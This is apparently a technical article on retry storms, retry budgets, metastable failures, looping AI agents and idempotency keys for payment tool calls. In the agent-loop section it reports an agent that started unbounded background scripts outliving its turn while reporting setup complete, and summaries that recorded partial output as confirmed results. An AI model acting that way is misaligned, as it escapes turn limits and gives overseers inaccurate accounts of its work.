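Limiting each request to three attempts still allows traffic to triple. A retry budget limits retries across a whole client. With a budget of one retry for every ten new requests, the load in the example never exceeds 770 requests per second. About 3,800 requests are queued when the fault ends, and the service has enough spare capacity to reduce the queue by 230 requests per second, so replies arrive in time again after about 12 seconds. Slides from a 2018 USENIX conference instead define the budget as 10% of all outgoing requests, which allows 778 requests per second.

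With the budget, a retry storm can sustain itself only above 1,000 / 1.1 = 909 new requests per second, rather than 333. A service that normally runs at 950 would still be at risk, so a budget doesn't replace spare capacity.

Engineers often implement the limit with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, and when the bucket is empty the client reports the failure without retrying. Amazon's version, which AWS built into its client libraries in 2016, lets clients retry freely while tokens remain and then only at a fixed rate. If each new request instead adds a tenth of a token, the bucket enforces the 10% budget but also allows short bursts. With 500 tokens in the bucket, the callers in the example could retry 500 scattered failures at once. In a complete outage, they would use up those tokens in under a second and then make 70 retries per second.

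Google suggests a simpler version that limits each process to 60 retries per minute. Unlike a percentage, that number needs adjusting whenever traffic changes. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, considers a circuit breaker that blocks retries but not first attempts.

Retry budgets reduce the number of requests that succeed during partial failures. If half of all attempts fail at random, allowing three attempts per request lets 87.5% of requests succeed, with 75% more traffic. A budget that limits retries to 10% of requests lets only 55% succeed. The client can't easily tell whether the service has capacity for the extra attempts, and a budget limits them as if it doesn't. For searches that take the service little work, a developer might reasonably choose a larger budget.

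The budget also has to cover enough calls to be useful. At one retry per ten calls, an agent that makes 12 tool calls would get only 1.2 retries, hardly enough to recover from one brief failure. If the harness shares one bucket per tool among all its agents, an agent can use retries that others didn't need, and a single limit caps the whole fleet's retries to a failing tool.

### Load shedding

The service can also protect itself through load shedding, which means rejecting some requests so that it can finish the rest. Google recommends keeping queues short for services with steady traffic, and immediately returning a "service unavailable" error when too many requests are in progress. It also describes serving the newest requests first, because whoever sent the oldest ones has probably stopped waiting.

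Suppose the service in the example limits its queue to 500 requests once it has resumed. An accepted request then waits at most half a second, so its caller is still waiting when the reply arrives. At a load of 2,100, the service completes 1,000 requests per second and rejects the other 1,100. Requests that succeed need no retry, so the load falls to 1,433 in the next round of attempts, then to 1,022 and 720, and the storm ends without any change to the callers.

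This works only if rejecting a request uses almost none of the service's capacity. If the service has to check a password and query a database before it can reject a request, the rejections may use up its capacity. The example also shows that a retry storm continues only if the service wastes capacity on requests that will fail, however many retries it receives.

### Metastable failures

Researchers call this kind of trap a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a temporary failure whose effect persists after its cause has gone. The system enters a state with little goodput (throughput of useful work) after a trigger, such as a spike in traffic, and stays there.

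*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual account of metastable failure, which comes from Bronson and colleagues (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2022). In that account, the failure is an overload that sustains itself. The trigger and the sustaining effect can each either add work or reduce capacity, which gives four classes. In the example, the trigger reduced capacity and the retries then added work.

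Alvaro and colleagues add a way to calculate when a system is at risk. Their model tracks the number of requests in the system, the number of failed requests waiting for a retry, and the probability of each change in these numbers. A group of states is metastable if a system that enters it will eventually leave but has only a small chance of doing so over a short period. This definition distinguishes a metastable system from one that receives more work than it can ever handle. It also explains why textbook queueing theory does not account for the problem, because a basic queue without retries either drains or grows and has no metastable states.

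The paper's main example is a server that can process 10 requests per second and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. After a 200-second spike to 20 requests per second, the queue stayed full for at least another 600 seconds. In the model, the turning point is a queue of roughly 65 to 100 requests, which is consistent with the timeout because the server takes nine seconds to process 90 waiting requests. The server recovered quickly when arrivals fell to 8 per second, although the worst-case rule above would have required fewer than 2.5. Such a low rate was probably unnecessary because the queue holds only about 100 requests, so replies are barely late and some still arrive in time.

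The model replaces individual timeouts and retries with average rates, so it has to be calibrated against short simulations. Once calibrated, it can map the risky settings in milliseconds, whereas one load test can take a day or more to set up and run.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues dispute the definition. They argue that overload is a symptom, and that the underlying fault is a cycle in which each part of a system disturbs another by trying to stabilize itself. For example, a client that receives no reply sends a retry, and the server takes longer to reach new requests because it is working through duplicates. Whether this fault becomes a failure depends on scheduling, the order in which the system does its work. Their definition also covers failures that don't look like overload, such as an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating.

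The disagreement affects the remedy. In their model, a server can process 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, and clients retry every four steps until they get a reply. A large enough spike makes the backlog grow without limit. Switching to exponential backoff ended the failure because the new traffic is below the server's capacity and longer waits reduce the number of retries in any given period. The result differs from Brooker's because Brooker's clients stop after three retries and face a long overload, so backoff only delays a fixed number of attempts.

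Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer that the server process first attempts before retries. In their model, this also ended the failure, without the delay that backoff adds. In the 700-request example, first attempts would then succeed on time and leave capacity to process 300 requests per second from the backlog. The server has to know which requests are retries, and the USENIX slides list this among the details a client can send with each request. But the evidence for this remedy comes from a small model, and it would not work if a client labeled its retries as new requests.

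### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

A lack of jitter prolonged a major Google Cloud outage in June 2025, according to Vercel's guide. Tasks in Service Control, a system that checks requests to Google Cloud, restarted without randomized exponential backoff. They all accessed the same table in Spanner, Google's distributed database, and overloaded the infrastructure beneath it. Engineers had to limit how quickly new tasks started. Recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the us-central1 region and about 40 minutes elsewhere.

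The two-hour difference is only a rough guide to the damage, since regions also differ in size and traffic. These were restarting programs, so a budget on request retries would not have covered them. An agent platform that restarts thousands of interrupted tasks after an outage faces the same risk, which it can reduce by starting them gradually and at random times.

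## When a looping agent behaves like a retry storm

An ordinary client resends the same request, and its code can count the attempts. Agents rely on such clients, but a language model can also repeat an attempt in different words, which is harder to detect.

### Where an agent system repeats a call

At least five parts of an agent system can repeat a call, often with no record of what the other parts have already tried. One is the workflow engine, which tracks a multi-step job and reruns the steps that fail.

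| Part of the system | What it repeats |
|---|---|
| Client library | One network request to a model or a tool, unchanged |
| Harness | A model call or tool call that returned an error |
| Workflow engine | A whole step, which may contain several calls |
| Model | The same attempt in a new form, on a later turn |
| Sub-agent | A whole subtask, including calls the main agent already made |

Default retry limits vary. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Python library retries a failed request twice. Pinecone's *Retries and Resilience* lists three retries over HTTP and five over gRPC for its database, which agents can use for document search. The HTTP retries apply to requests that change data as well as reads. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* lists five attempts for Google's AI library, with waits that double up to 60 seconds.

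Temporal's *Retry policies* describes a workflow engine that, by default, retries a failed step without limit. It waits one second after the first failure, doubles the wait after each further failure up to 100 seconds, and continues until the step succeeds or reaches a limit set by the developer. A step that always fails immediately would run about 870 times in a day. If that step is a model call through OpenAI's library, each run can make three requests, so the model provider could receive about 2,600 requests that day. Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* warns that one stuck workflow can cost far more than intended or use up a quota that other callers share. The documentation for Triton AI, a language-model service at the University of California San Diego, notes that retrying a model call can create a second response and a second charge.

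The model's own retries are the hardest to count. Suppose the database behind a customer search is down. The model searches for "Jane Smith invoice", then for "J. Smith March bill", then tries to open the customer's page in a browser, then asks a sub-agent to find the invoice. All four attempts depend on the same broken database, but a counter of identical calls records each only once. A counter for each tool would do little better, since agents often switch tools after a failure, as they did in the MCP-Injector experiment.

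The service can't identify these repeats either. OpenAI's library marks its own retries with a count, but a reworded call from the model arrives as a new request. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer that servers process first attempts before retries, but such a server would give the reworded call the same priority as new work.

### What a loop costs

A harness normally sends the model the whole history on every turn. If the history starts at C tokens and each failed turn adds d tokens, the model reads C tokens on the first turn, C + d on the second and C + (n − 1)d on turn n. The total over n turns is

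nC + d × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so a loop that lasts four times as long costs more than four times as much.

Prompt caching reduces the cost. The provider stores its processed version of the text the model has already read and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. The last column of the table converts the total into full-price tokens for C = 20,000 and d = 500, assuming for illustration that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

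| Failed turns | Tokens read | Of which new | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 222,500 | 24,500 | 44,300 |
| 50 | 1,612,500 | 44,500 | 201,300 |
| 200 | 13,950,000 | 119,500 | 1,502,550 |

Caching makes the 50-turn loop about eight times cheaper, but the total cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Chaves (2026) makes the same point about coding agents in *The Context Tax*, noting that 25 tool calls with a 500,000-token history mean reading that history 25 times, or 12.5 million tokens. The analysis comes from LangWatch, a vendor, and Chaves uses it to argue for shortening histories more often.

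### Loops without an effective limit

Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for code in which no such limit works. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers actions that are costly or keep enlarging the agent's stored data, without an effective bound. A feedback path leads from a step's result back to that step, such as from the model to a tool and back to the model.

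A loop is unbounded if its only exit depends on the model's output, because the model may never produce the required output. The bound also has to cover the whole loop, including restarts. If an evaluator program restarts the agent each time it rejects an answer, a limit of 10 turns per run could still allow an unlimited number of runs.

The tool IAL-Scan reads source code without running it. It builds a graph of model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, finds the cycles and checks whether a limit applies to each one. In 6,549 public Python repositories that use any of eight agent frameworks, it found 340 candidate loops. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

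Retries without a limit were the largest group, with 17 of the 68. Another 16 were unlimited sequences of tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit. For example, when the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The number of calls has no limit, and the history grows with each one.

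The affected projects make up 0.7% of the repositories. That figure measures missing limits, not how often agents loop. Hou and colleagues did not observe the 68 loops running out of control, and their definition excludes an agent that wastes 50 turns within a working limit. IAL-Scan also missed seven failures that were found in a review of alerts from two comparison methods. Two repeat runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68 because the language-model filter gave different answers.

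### Loops in running agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to cause loops in agents that had email, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Their four attempts had quite different results:

1. A researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
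3. Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare projects. Flux treated its own messages as coming from a copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The researchers caused these loops deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often loops occur in normal use. The nine-day exchange also used less than 4% as many tokens as the 50-turn example. The background scripts are a greater concern for anyone who relies on turn limits, because the scripts kept running after Ash finished its turn.

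People can also see a loop where there isn't one. The study began after two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly and their owner shut one down. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages.

A user's post on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes a much more expensive case. Over about 16 hours in July 2026, the coding agent Codex made about 25,660 model and API calls on the user's computer without completing one of the images it was supposed to generate. One session started 76 times in 29 hours. On July 29, the sessions compacted their histories 399 times, replacing older messages with a summary to save space. Over a longer period, the user counted 9.31 billion tokens of context traffic, 97.9% of it from the cache.

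The user suspects a fault in the Codex client, but this is an inference from one person's logs. Those logs contained no authentication, quota, rate-limit or image-generation errors. The sessions kept checking for images that never arrived, so a limit on failed calls would not have stopped them.

### Do failed attempts make later ones worse?

A failed attempt usually stays in the history, where the model may copy a wrong address or a mistaken conclusion from it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, calls this context contamination and models its effect on a task with T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on every later attempt. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and each later one with p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within K attempts is

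1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang applies this to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on a benchmark of real software bugs. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance, three attempts would solve 98.6%. In the model, the difference arises because the chance of success drops to 11.3% after a failure. With eight steps per task, this makes the error rate per step 7.1 times higher after a failure.

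The close fit is not evidence of contamination, because Yang calculated the 11.3% from the same 81.2% that the model then reproduces. Differences in task difficulty can explain the result equally well. If Verdent always solved 69.3% of the tasks, never solved 17.1%, and had an even chance on each attempt at the remaining 13.6%, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any contamination.

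The paper's other data support this explanation. The agent USEagent started each attempt with no earlier failures in its history. It solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts, each with a 33.2% chance of success, would have solved 86.7%. This shortfall is more than twice as large as Verdent's, and Yang attributes it to some tasks being harder than others. That should also explain at least part of Verdent's shortfall.

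Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps, but this follows from the assumption that every failure raises the error rate. A failed attempt can also help the next one. For example, if the error message names a missing field, keeping that message in the history makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.

The paper's formula for dividing a fixed number of calls between longer tasks and more attempts is wrong, because a sign error in the proof makes a minimum look like a maximum. With a 12% error rate, no contamination and 100 calls, the formula gives ten attempts at a ten-step task, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 96.2%. Twenty attempts at a five-step task would almost never all fail.

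It remains plausible that a failed attempt left in the history contaminates the retry. A fairly simple experiment could measure this by retrying the same failed tasks with and without the failed attempt in the history and comparing the results.

### When many agents become a storm

A retry storm needs many clients, a shared bottleneck and a failure that increases the load. One looping agent rarely meets these conditions. If it takes five seconds to generate each call, it makes at most 0.2 calls per second. It would take 5,000 such agents to fill the capacity of a service that can process 1,000 requests per second. A single agent mostly wastes its own tokens and time, although it can also exhaust a small shared quota.

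A loop can be widespread without causing a retry storm. *Auto-Compaction*, a third-party guide to the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, quotes a developer's comment from March 2026 about sessions that repeatedly failed to compact their histories. In 1,279 sessions, compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row, and the failures wasted about 250,000 API calls per day. Those calls were expensive, but they averaged only about three per second worldwide.

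A fleet of agents is more likely to overload a shared tool that fails quickly than one that fails slowly. Suppose 9,000 agents repeatedly call a tool that can handle 1,000 calls per second. The tool takes ten seconds to reply, and each agent then spends five seconds generating its next call, so together they make 600 calls per second. If the tool starts rejecting every call immediately, the agents no longer wait ten seconds between calls, and the load rises to 1,800 calls per second. If the tool instead takes longer to fail, the load falls because each agent has to wait. In either case, an agent that responds to a failed search by starting three sub-agents can add load, because three clients are now calling the tool instead of one.

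The server that runs the model is another shared bottleneck. Zhang and Wang tested vLLM, a program for serving language models, on one GPU. They sent requests with prompts of about 12,000 tokens at 60% of the server's capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Clients gave up on a request after 120 seconds and retried it up to three times.

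Without retries, all three tested models recovered during the 12 minutes. With retries, four attempts per request raised the load from 60% to 240%. The clients received no answer to any request first sent in those 12 minutes.

Cancelling abandoned requests did not restore service in any run with retries and no other control, even though it stops the server from computing answers for clients that have left. Across the three models, only 13% to 38% of the requests from the 12 minutes eventually received an answer. A likely reason, based on detailed traces of one model, is that retries waited in the queue for about two minutes, and the server typically started on them less than half a second before they timed out. It then discarded the work, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens the server computed were for requests it later cancelled. The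 cache gave retries no extra help because they reused only the opening 2,000 tokens that all prompts shared.

Two other remedies did restore service. A budget that limited retries to 10% of first attempts worked by rejecting most retries, but about half the requests from the spike never received an answer. Request coalescing, which attaches a retry to the copy of the request already running, delivered every answer, though a third to a half of those from the spike came late. Coalescing failed when the server cancelled abandoned requests immediately, because the retry then had nothing to join. Having the server wait ten seconds before cancelling fixed this.

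Coalescing retries suits an agent that is 40 steps into a task, because a late answer is usually better than none. It requires the harness to send the same identifier with every attempt, and OpenAI's library doesn't create one by default. Coalescing also can't catch the model's own repeats, since a reworded attempt is a new prompt.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for some agents. Its clients sent new requests on a fixed schedule without waiting for replies. A single agent does wait for each reply, and Zhang and Wang did not test that case. The size of the spike also mattered. All three models recovered despite retries after a spike of 1.5 times capacity, which left a backlog of only 54 seconds. With a ten-minute timeout, the same problem could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes.

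### How the remedies fail

Adding more recovery machinery does not necessarily help. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) compared two versions of an agent on 53 questions that require search and file handling. The version with expanded planning and recovery answered 27 correctly, against 29 for the original. There were 282 tool failures in its logs, compared with 170 for the original, and its estimated cost was $232 instead of $197. Six answers became wrong and four became right, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the expanded planning and recovery had no visible benefit.

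Turn limits are the simplest protection, and they work even when nobody can tell why the agent is looping. However, a limit low enough to stop a loop early will also interrupt long tasks that are going well. At the sizes in the cost table, raising the limit from 50 to 200 turns increases the worst case from 1.6 million tokens to 14 million. Separate limits also multiply. If an agent has ten turns and can start a sub-agent with ten turns of its own on each, the sub-agents can use 100 turns in total. The harness can prevent this by setting one turn allowance for the whole task and passing what remains to each sub-agent, as with deadlines. It also has to track background scripts and scheduled jobs, which turn limits don't cover.

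A token budget limits spending more directly, and all sub-agents can share one. It needs to weight cached tokens by their price, or a long but healthy session will look like a runaway loop. It gives little protection against repeated actions that use few tokens, such as sending the same short email 50 times. It can also run out partway through a task, for instance after the agent has charged a customer but before it has recorded the order, so the harness should reserve enough tokens for the agent to finish or report what remains undone.

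Repeated-call detectors can stop a loop much sooner. The usual version compares each tool call with recent ones and stops the agent after several identical calls. It misses reworded calls, and it can stop an agent that is correctly checking every minute whether a long job has finished. Counting failures per underlying service would catch the four attempts to find Jane Smith's invoice, if someone has recorded which tools depend on which service. The Codex case had no failures to count. A limit on calls without a finished image would have caught it, but a developer has to define progress for each kind of task. Training the model not to repeat invalid calls would reduce loops, but it wouldn't replace these limits.

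Clearing the context removes failed attempts and reduces the number of tokens each later turn reads. If the harness reset the context to the original 20,000 tokens after every ten turns, the 50-turn loop would read 1.1 million tokens instead of 1.6 million. But a model with no record of a failed approach may try it again. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a bug that made the model seem "forgetful and repetitive" in some Claude Code sessions by clearing its older reasoning on every turn.

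Summaries can introduce errors. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which Claude Code's summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, and later sessions relied on them. Compaction itself can also fail and retry repeatedly, as it did in the 1,279 sessions. Claude Code's developers fixed that by stopping automatic compaction after three consecutive failures.

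Before clearing an agent's history, a harness should save a list of the calls the agent has made, including every write whose outcome is unknown. If the only record of a timed-out charge was in the deleted history, the model has no reason to check whether the customer has already paid.

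## Making a repeated action safe with idempotency keys

A saved list of unresolved writes lets an agent return to a timed-out charge even after the harness has cleared the agent's history. Resending the charge is still dangerous unless the payment service can recognize the repeat. An idempotency key lets the service do so, provided the service handles keys properly and the caller sends the same key each time.

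### Actions that are already safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent when doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent by nature, because a second request leaves the ticket closed. Creating a $40 charge isn't, because each request creates another charge. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) lists the HTTP request types PUT (replace a record) and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST (usually create a record) or PATCH (change part of one).

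A tool author can sometimes make an action safe to repeat by changing what the tool accepts. Repeating "add $40 of store credit" can add the credit twice, so the tool could accept "set the store credit to $140" instead. This is safe to repeat as long as nothing else changes the balance between attempts. If another agent adds $25 in between, the repeat erases that $25. A conditional write, such as "set the credit to $140 if the record is still at version 7", prevents this because it can succeed only once. The first success moves the record to version 8.

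A new charge or an email has no earlier value to replace, so the service needs another way to recognize a repeat.

### What the service does with a key

Suppose the agent charges $40 for order 5521 and attaches a key. A typical service handles the request in five steps:

1. It checks the request. In API v1, which covers most of Stripe's payment services, a request that fails here because of invalid parameters or a rate limit does not use up the key.
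2. It claims the key by writing it to a table that accepts each key only once, often with a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of its parameters.
3. It creates the charge.
4. It stores the result beside the key.
5. When another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result and creates no charge.

The service has to claim the key before it charges the customer. If it only checked for an earlier result, two copies of the request could arrive together, and the service could find no result for either and charge the customer twice. All copies of the server have to share one table of keys, since a retry may reach a different machine.

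A crash between the third and fourth steps leaves a claimed key with no result. If the charge is a row in the same database, the service can write the charge and the result in one transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. If a separate card network makes the charge, no single transaction can cover both, so the service has to send its own key to the network or look the charge up there before it continues.

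A duplicate may arrive while the first request is still running. Jena and colleagues recommend a 409 (conflict) reply, and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises the caller to wait and resend with the same key and parameters. An agent that resends with a new key could start a second charge.

Services differ in how they handle a repeated key with changed parameters. Suppose the $40 charge times out, the agent finds that the price is actually $45, and it sends $45 with the old key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe compares the new parameters with the original ones and returns an error because they differ. According to PAYONE's *Idempotent requests*, that payment provider treats the second request as a retry of the first, even though the contents differ. If the $40 charge has finished, the agent gets the reply for that charge and may conclude that the customer paid $45.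 With either service, the agent can safely send the correction with a new key only after establishing that the $40 charge neither succeeded nor is still running.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps API v1 keys for at least 24 hours, and reusing a key after Stripe has removed it can create a second charge. Stripe therefore advises callers not to retry after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to look for the charge in its records instead. Putting the order number in the charge's metadata makes that search easier. A workflow engine that retries without limit, as Temporal does by default, can still be retrying after the key has expired.

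The hardest case is a first attempt that ended in a server error (HTTP 500). Stripe treats a 500 as an unknown outcome, because the operation may have had effects before it failed. Its API v1 stores the 500 and returns it for every repeat of the request, even if Stripe later repairs the charge. The caller has to learn of the repair by looking up the charge or from a webhook, a message that Stripe sends to the caller's server. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer design, which runs failed requests again under the same key and recognizes repeats for 30 days. *Idempotency*, from the documentation of the payments company Ripple, describes deleting the key's record after a failure so that the caller can retry, which is safe only if the failed attempt had no effects.

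### Why looking first is not enough

If a service doesn't support keys, the caller can instead look up recent charges and resend only if the charge is missing. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) built this check into a wrapper around an agent's tools. They acknowledge that without keys "a small window" remains for duplicates. But a proof by Li (2026) in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* shows that the caller has no control over the size of that window.

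Li's standard is exactly-once success, meaning every required effect happened and none happened more often than required. The first proposition is that no policy can guarantee exactly-once success by reading back alone if a timed-out request may still take effect at an unknown later time.

For the proof, suppose a charge times out at noon. In one case, the network lost the request, so it will never run. In the other, the request is waiting in a queue and will run at 12:10. Suppose also that the policy always completes a lost payment within five minutes.

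1. If the network lost the request, only a new request can complete the payment, so the policy sends one by 12:05.
2. If the request is waiting in the queue, every lookup before 12:10 finds no charge, exactly as if the network had lost it. The agent has the same information, so the policy again sends a new request by 12:05.
3. The service carries out the new request and then, at 12:10, the original. The customer pays twice.

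Being more patient doesn't solve the problem. A policy that waits an hour fails when the original runs after 70 minutes. In general, if the policy completes every lost payment within time T, and a new charge takes time λ to appear in lookups, Li shows that the policy creates a duplicate whenever the original runs after a delay

δ > T + λ

The argument works for any δ greater than T, because a lookup can't show a charge that hasn't happened yet, and the lag only makes the charge take longer to appear.

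Choosing at random doesn't help either, because an agent that resends half the time would leave half of the lost payments unmade and make half of the late ones twice.

The result assumes that the policy must complete every lost payment. An agent that never resends, and reports the payment as uncertain, creates no duplicates but leaves lost payments unmade. The result also assumes that lookups show only finished charges, so it wouldn't apply to a service that also listed waiting requests. Finally, it assumes that the agent can't stop the original request. If the service confirmed a cancellation as final, a new request would be safe. A refunded duplicate still counts as a duplicate under Li's definition, because the customer paid twice before getting the money back.

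The most practical exception is a known limit on the delay. Suppose a service guarantees that every request will run within 60 seconds of the timeout or not at all, and that new charges will appear in lookups within 120 seconds. The agent can wait 180 seconds after the timeout, look up the charge once and decide correctly whether to retry. Li notes that few services document such a limit. A service could create one by extending the deadline checks that Google recommends so that it rejects any request whose deadline has passed.

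### Why resending with the same key works

In the second proposition, Li assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome when a request is repeated, and resumes an interrupted batch of writes where it stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it.

Idempotency keys and retries together make the action take effect exactly once. At most one copy of the request takes effect because every copy carries the same key, including any still waiting in a queue or delivered twice by the network. At least one takes effect because the agent resends the request until it gets an acknowledgement.

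In the noon example, the agent can resend the request with the same key at 12:01 without knowing what happened to the original. The new request creates the charge whether the network lost the original or the original is still in the queue. If it is in the queue, the service recognizes its key at 12:10 and doesn't create a second charge.

The agent must include the key in the first attempt, because it can't add one to a request it has already sent. This also protects against the network delivering a successful request twice, when the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

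The proposition also assumes that the service stores keys permanently. The payment company Nuvei keeps a key's result for fifteen minutes and treats a later request with that key as a new operation. If the agent resends a request with the same key at 12:01 and the delayed original arrives at 12:20, the customer pays twice. A key that expires is therefore reliable only if delays are shorter than its lifetime, a condition that is much easier to meet with a lifetime of 24 hours than with one of fifteen minutes.

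The second half of the proof assumes that an acknowledgement means the request succeeded. Stripe's API v1 meets the first assumption as Li words it, but once it has stored a 500 error, it returns that error every time the agent resends the request. An agent that resends until the service reports success would therefore retry forever. Instead, it has to stop and look up the charge, or hand the question to a person. API v2 fits the proposition better because it can still complete the failed request.

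### Making a key that stays the same

The guarantee fails if a retry has a different key from the original, or if two separate payments share a key. Preventing both is harder for an agent than for ordinary code, because a model can word the same request differently or take different steps the second time.

Jena and colleagues recommend a random identifier as the key. AWS's guidance for agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends calculating the key from a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input. The two conflict less than they seem to, because AWS mainly objects to random keys created at the time of the retry, and the harness can avoid that problem by creating a random key once and saving it.

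The table compares the main choices. Its last column applies to cases where the model changes a description or another detail when it repeats a request.

| How the caller makes the key | Two intended $40 charges | The agent restarts | The model rewords the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, new on every call | Both happen | New key, possible double charge | New key, possible double charge |
| Random, one per intended payment, saved | Both happen | Same key | Same key, but the service may reject the change |
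| Hash of the content | Only the first happens | Same key | New key, possible double charge |
| Position in the workflow | Both happen | Same key only if the steps repeat exactly | Same key, but the service may reject the change |
| Order number and purpose | Both happen if the orders differ | Same key | Same key, but the service may reject the change |

A random key prevents a duplicate after a crash only if the record of it survives. Suppose the harness creates a key in memory, sends the charge and crashes. The restarted agent sees an unpaid order, creates a new key and charges the customer again. Clearing the context can also cause a duplicate charge if the key exists only in the model's history. The model may also change a key it still has. In two of Li's test runs, the agent sent a new key with the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both runs ended in a duplicate.

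The harness can recalculate a hash after a restart, but a retry and a second, identical payment produce the same hash. Suppose a customer places two orders for $40 gift cards in one conversation, and each call contains only the customer's number and the amount. Both calls have the same hash, so the service returns the first success again, and the agent reports two payments when the shop has received one. AWS's recipe hashes the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the request body. Identical charges then get different hashes if they are in different conversations, but not if they are in the same one. Adding the order number to the request would give the two gift card charges different hashes.

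Mansoor and colleagues hash the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a "timestamp bucket", which rounds the time to an interval. The bucket does no harm while the wrapper keeps using the key it first calculated. If a restarted agent recalculates the key, the time may have moved into the next bucket. For two requests g seconds apart and buckets B seconds long, with g less than B, the chance that they fall in different buckets is

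g / B

With five-minute buckets, a retry that recalculates the key 30 seconds later has a 10% chance of getting a new one. Two separate, identical payments one minute apart have an 80% chance of sharing a key. Longer buckets reduce the first risk but increase the second. The key would also change if the restarted agent, or a sub-agent that takes over the task, had a new identifier.

Keys based on a step's position, such as "run 812, step 3", suit a fixed program in which step 3 is always the charge. But an agent may take different steps after a restart. If it looks up the customer's address first, the charge becomes step 4 and gets a new key, so the customer may pay twice. If step 3 is now a charge for a different customer, Stripe would reject the reused key, whereas PAYONE would return the first customer's result.

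Stripe also suggests deriving the key from an object such as a shopping cart, which is probably the best starting point for an agent because an order number stays the same however the model words the request. One order can still need several charges, for instance a deposit and a balance, or a second attempt after the bank declines a card. For this reason, it is safer to use the order to find a saved key than to use the order number as the key:

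1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a record for "order 5521, full payment" with a random key and the exact request, and saves it to disk.
2. It sends that request with that key.
3. After a timeout or a restart, it finds the record by order and purpose and resends the saved request, ignoring any new wording or key from the model.
4. It creates a new key only when it has established that the first attempt failed and is no longer running, as after a declined card.

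Someone still has to decide what counts as one intended payment. If the tool accepts only a customer and an amount, the harness cannot determine whether a second $40 call is a retry. The tool could require an order number, or it could require the model to label each call as new or repeated, though the model may get the label wrong.

A random key is also harder to guess. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses a key might retrieve another client's stored reply, and advise services to combine the key with something that identifies the client. Stripe asks callers to keep email addresses and other personal details out of keys.

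### What the protocols offer

HTTP has no finished standard for idempotency keys. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has considered nine versions of a proposal since July 2021, when IETF's *I-D Action* (2021) announced the first. The eighth, by Jena and Dalal (2025), expired in April 2026. The current draft, by Jena and colleagues, is dated 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027.

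Many companies use idempotency keys, but in different forms. The draft lists Stripe and Adyen among those with a header called "Idempotency-Key", while PayPal calls its header "PayPal-Request-Id" and Square puts the key in the body of the request. According to the draft, a harness can't assume a call is safe to retry just because it includes the standard header, since a service that doesn't support the header may ignore it. The draft also lets services differ somewhat on what a repeated request should return, and that wording is still under discussion.

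Model Context Protocol (2026) describes optional, advisory annotations that a tool can carry, including "idempotentHint", which defaults to false. The documentation for MCP's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, warns that these annotations may not describe the tool accurately and that clients should never base decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

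Even when set honestly, the hint can't describe a typical payment tool. A tool that accepts an optional key is idempotent only when the caller sends one, but the hint has one value for the whole tool. The hint also can't specify how long the key lasts or what happens after a failed first attempt.

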